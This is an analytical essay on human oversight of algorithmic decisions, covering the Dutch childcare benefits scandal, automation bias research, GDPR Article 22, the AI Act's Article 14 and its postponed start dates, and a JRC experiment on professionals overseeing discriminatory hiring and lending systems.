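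In *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc say the Dutch childcare benefits scandal illustrates their theory. They suggest that it also made the civil servants they surveyed soon afterwards more alert to discrimination and biased algorithms. Officials may have looked no further when they saw a high-risk case, often from a foreign applicant, but the published evidence cannot confirm this.

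The model selected almost 93,000 applications, about 26,000 of them for childcare, and officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of cases. This rate does not by itself show deference, because the model was supposed to find applications with errors. If it worked, careful officials would also have reduced most of them. The law was very strict too, and in 2021 the government itself said that officials had, in hindsight, applied it too strictly to the people selected. The high rate could come from a good model, a harsh law or officials who trusted the model too readily, and these explanations cannot be separated without a comparison group.

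An official Dutch study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), later compared 1,200 applications that the model had selected with 1,200 that other checks had selected. For childcare, the comparison group consisted of people who received large amounts, which the administration had considered a risk in itself.

| Childcare applications | Selected by the model | Selected for a high benefit |
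|---|---|---|
| Officials wrote to ask for information | 448 of 600 | 499 of 600 |
| Applicant sent no reply, or an incomplete one | 221 of 448 | 197 of 499 |
| Officials then sent a reminder | 71 of 221 | 14 of 197 |

Officials seldom reminded people in either group, and without a reminder they went straight to cutting or stopping the benefit. When the model had selected the case, they reminded people more often and also phoned more often, in 140 of 1,200 cases compared with 83. The study found no sign that officials treated the model's cases more harshly than others. The largest difference was that they more often marked the model's cases for special handling in future, although this seldom led to another check.

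For rent benefit, the study compared people the model had labelled as high risk with people an official had labelled as high risk. This could have shown whether the source of the label affected officials' decisions. But officials had usually checked the second group shortly before and had little left to ask. They sent a letter in only 12 of 600 cases, so the comparison was uninformative.

The childcare comparison does not rule out automation bias. Applications in both groups reached officials with a reason for suspicion, so officials may have trusted the label too much in both. The researchers recorded which steps officials took but deliberately did not judge whether the decisions were right, because rules and information had changed since. Commission errors therefore cannot be counted, since it is not known which reductions were wrong. The study also does not count omission errors among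 the applications that the model had not selected.

The model's discrimination could also have done harm even if officials had not deferred to it. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 foreign applicants each submit an application, and 10% of the applications in each group contain a mistake. The model sends 50 Dutch and 200 foreign applications to officials, who check them all perfectly. They will find about 5 mistakes among the Dutch applications and 20 among the foreign ones. Foreign applicants then lose benefits four times as often, although they made no more mistakes. Better checking would not remove this difference, because it comes from how many applications the model sends from each group.

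The harm also had sources other than the model. The model selected more than 80,000 people, of whom about 5,500 are officially recognised victims of the scandal. Other victims came to the administration's attention through its search for organised fraud, in which employees themselves looked up people's nationalities. After criminals had brought people from Bulgaria to the Netherlands to claim benefits in their names, the administration focused more heavily on fraud, partly because of political choices. This gave officials reasons to be severe that were unrelated to a computer's advice.

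## Legal duties of human oversight and the evidence for them

Officials manually checked the applications that the Dutch benefits model selected, but this did not prevent the harm. European law relies heavily on the same safeguard, a person who reviews the software's output and can reject it.

### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions, for example when the person has explicitly consented, but even then they can ask for a human to step in and can contest the decision.

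If a bank employee makes the final decision on a loan, the decision is no longer solely automated. Banks therefore have a reason to put an employee at the end of the process, whether or not that employee checks anything. In the Schufa case, which concerned a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice limited this way around the rule on solely automated decisions. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on the score.

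The legal status of a credit score depends partly on how much people defer to it. This deference is hard to establish from a lender's records, because loan officers who read every file may agree with an accurate score as often as those who never check it.

The European Commission has proposed rewording Article 22 as part of a package to simplify digital rules. The EU's data protection bodies, the EDPB and EDPS (2026), asked for clarification of the change. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal* reports that they want to keep the article as a prohibition in principle. A draft compromise among member states left the change out, according to the digital rights network EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The European Parliament had not adopted its own by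 late November, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), so the existing Article 22 remains in force.

### Article 14 and automation bias

The AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, names automation bias. Its rule on human oversight, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring and lending. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to keep in mind that they may be "automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output, interpret that output correctly, "disregard, override or reverse" it, and stop the system.

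Article 14 concerns what reviewers are in a position to do. It does not require anyone to measure whether they over-rely on the system or catch its mistakes, so a provider might try to meet the awareness duty with a warning on the screen. The article is aimed mainly at providers, but the organisation using the software controls many of the conditions that seem to affect deference, such as workload and supervisors' rules. A separate article requires that organisation to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

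The strictest rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although police, border and asylum authorities can be exempt. How much the second person helps depends on whether both make mistakes for the same reason. If each reviewer would accept 40% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept 16%, but the share could be as high as 40% if the same thing misleads them, such as a high confidence figure on the screen.

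### When the duties apply

Article 14 does not yet bind anyone. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force six days earlier, postponed them. The main reasons it gives are that the technical standards and the national authorities that will enforce the rules were not ready in time.

| Type of high-risk system | Original start | New start |
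|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and lending | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under EU safety law and their safety components | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems on the market before the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole model, so a provider that sold one copy of its recruitment software in 2027 could keep selling the same version for years without meeting the duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

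The same regulation also softened a duty that was already in force. The AI Act had required organisations to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it, but now they only have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge. Training is one of the more obvious ways to give reviewers the awareness of automation bias that Article 14 is supposed to secure, so the change weakens one means of achieving it.

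### What the rules assume

Rules of this kind work only if certain things are true of the people who carry them out.

| Assumption | Findings that bear on it |
|---|---|
| People who are aware of automation bias are less prone to it | The Graz error warning led students to open more pages but did not clearly improve their choices |
| People who are formally responsible check more | Accountability reduced errors in old flight simulations, but the Graz responsibility text had no detectable effect in a small sample |
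| People who can override a system correct its errors and discrimination | Hotline staff in Allegheny County rejected many wrong scores, but most participants in the American hiring experiment went along with extreme racial bias |

The evidence on awareness is indirect because the Graz warning was about the software's errors, whereas Article 14 concerns reviewers' awareness of their own tendency to over-rely on a system and so miss its errors.

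### Professionals overseeing a discriminatory system

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested the third assumption by asking 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking to choose between applicants for jobs or loans in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

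The applicants were 528 members of the public who had completed two tasks. In one, they had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could. In the other, they received a loan of 100 units, worth €4.30, which grew to 300, and then decided how much to repay. They returned 108 units on average.

The researchers used these results to train models that predicted which applicants would be in the top 30%. The "generic" models used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality. The generic models were right about 91% of the time and the fair ones about 85%, but the researchers did not test them on a separate set of people, so both figures may be too high.

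Each professional first said which characteristics mattered to them and which type of applicant they preferred, then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Of the professionals, 460 had no AI, 474 had a fair system and 477 had a generic one. The screen listed each applicant's six characteristics, and the AI graded each characteristic and the applicant overall. People with the generic system read that relying on it could lead them to discriminate, while those with the fair system read that relying on it would keep them from discriminating by gender or nationality. The researchers paid everyone according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

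Gaudeul and colleagues report in a conference abstract that the professionals followed the AI in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased. People who ignored the AI and chose at random would match its advice half the time. Following it in one pair out of ten and choosing at random in the rest would produce a rate of 55% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55). Most would have earned more by always following the AI, and those who had it earned no more than those who did not. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias.

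The unit behind the study has published two summaries of it. EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab (2025) reported that they were "just as likely to follow advice" from fair and unfair systems. Both statements are accurate, but someone who read only the second might think that overseers usually followed biased advice.

The AI still affected who was successful. Without it, the professionals favoured women over otherwise similar men. The gap disappeared with the fair system and reversed with the generic one, which strongly favoured men. The professionals also favoured Germans over Italians without AI, and the fair system did not remove that preference.

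Following the advice may not fully explain the shift towards men. The generic system's screen could show plus signs beside "male" and minus signs beside "female", while the fair system rated gender as irrelevant. These ratings may have changed how much attention people paid to gender, even if they ignored the overall grade. The warning about discrimination did not prevent the shift, but no group used the generic system without the warning, so the shift might have been larger without it.

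Gaudeul and colleagues correctly conclude that human oversight did not prevent discrimination, but their experiment can't show how much discrimination oversight removed, because the AI never decided alone. Participants sided with a strongly biased system only slightly more often than chance, so they cannot have passed on its full preference for men. They probably removed much of the bias, but they did so by disregarding most of the advice, including the good advice.

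Professionals who had said they preferred a certain type of applicant also chose that type more often, and the link was equally strong in all three groups. Gaudeul and colleagues write that people overrode the fair AI to suit their preferences and followed the generic AI more often when it agreed with them. But since the preferences had just as much influence without any AI, the simplest explanation is that people acted on them regardless of the advice, which would be ordinary discrimination and not selective adherence.

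Reviewers could add little in this task because they had only the six characteristics the software used. The child-protection workers in Colorado, by contrast, had the new report, which their score did not take into account. Reviewers with no additional information can only accept the software's assessment or substitute their own, and in this task the software's was usually better.

In follow-up interviews with 13 of the participants, interviewees saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. The group was small and self-selected, but their answers point to a weakness in Article 14, since the right to override a system does little for applicants if reviewers see their job as protecting the company's interest.

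### The case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who co-wrote the experimental studies of risk scores for defendants, argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In his view, people mostly cannot provide the required oversight, so the rules give a false sense of security. An agency can then defend a poor system by saying that a person makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, that person takes the blame instead of those who built or bought the system.

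The first part of this argument has a good deal of support, since reviewers in many experiments missed errors they could have caught. The part about blame is harder to assess. It fits the Patriot missile operators, who had almost no time to object, but the Canadian judges and lawyers felt that risk tools protected them from blame. Perhaps reviewers risk blame only when they depart from the software's advice, which would encourage deference in both cases.

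Critics have proposed requiring evidence that oversight works. Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the AI Act, argued that people should monitor AI only where they are proven to prevent harm in the given case. An article in The Parliament Magazine called for the Act to make tests of this mandatory. It described an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Green would go further and have agencies justify both the system and the planned oversight before a democratic body approves them. Article 14 of the Act contains neither requirement.

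An employer could run a basic test by planting wrong recommendations among real ones and correcting any that reviewers accept. If reviewers caught 30 of 50 planted errors, their true detection rate would probably lie between 46% and 74%. The employer would also need to know how often reviewers reject correct advice. Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases and is right in 99% of them. If reviewers catch 60 of its 100 errors but override 1% of its 9,900 correct recommendations, they introduce 99 new errors, so the organisation ends up with 39 more errors than if it had followed every recommendation.

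### What oversight is for besides accuracy

One reply to the critics is that oversight also lets people contest decisions. A rejected applicant can explain a gap in their employment to a person, who can then change the decision. This is a good reason to have someone with real authority available, but not to have a person approve every case. Someone who reviews only contested decisions has a specific objection to consider and often new evidence. But people can contest only decisions they know about and have grounds to question, and job applicants seldom learn why they were rejected.

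Another reply is that somebody has to answer for a decision, and software cannot. A named reviewer gives the applicant, and later a court, someone to question. But accountability does not have to rest with a reviewer who had a minute to look at the case. The manager who bought the system can answer for it too, and usually has more power to change it. Managers can also detect errors that are visible only across many cases more easily than a reviewer who sees one file at a time. One such error is a model that sends far more foreign than Dutch families for checks.

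The strongest practical defence of human oversight is that people may catch rare, gross errors even if they miss subtle ones. *The Parliament Magazine* mentions drivers who took over when an autonomous car was getting into danger. Participants in the emissions experiment likewise caught most of the misspelled figures but far fewer of the errors that broke a reporting rule. If each of the 60 errors caught in the earlier example would have led to someone losing their home, and the 99 new ones caused short delays, the oversight would be well worth having.

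People may stop looking for errors when errors are rare, which may be why many students in the space-capsule simulation missed the aid's first mistake. Oversight is therefore most likely to catch a gross error when it is obvious without a search, as when a car drifts towards a wall. A false entry on the second page of an applicant's file can do just as much damage to the applicant, but a reviewer has to open the page to find it.
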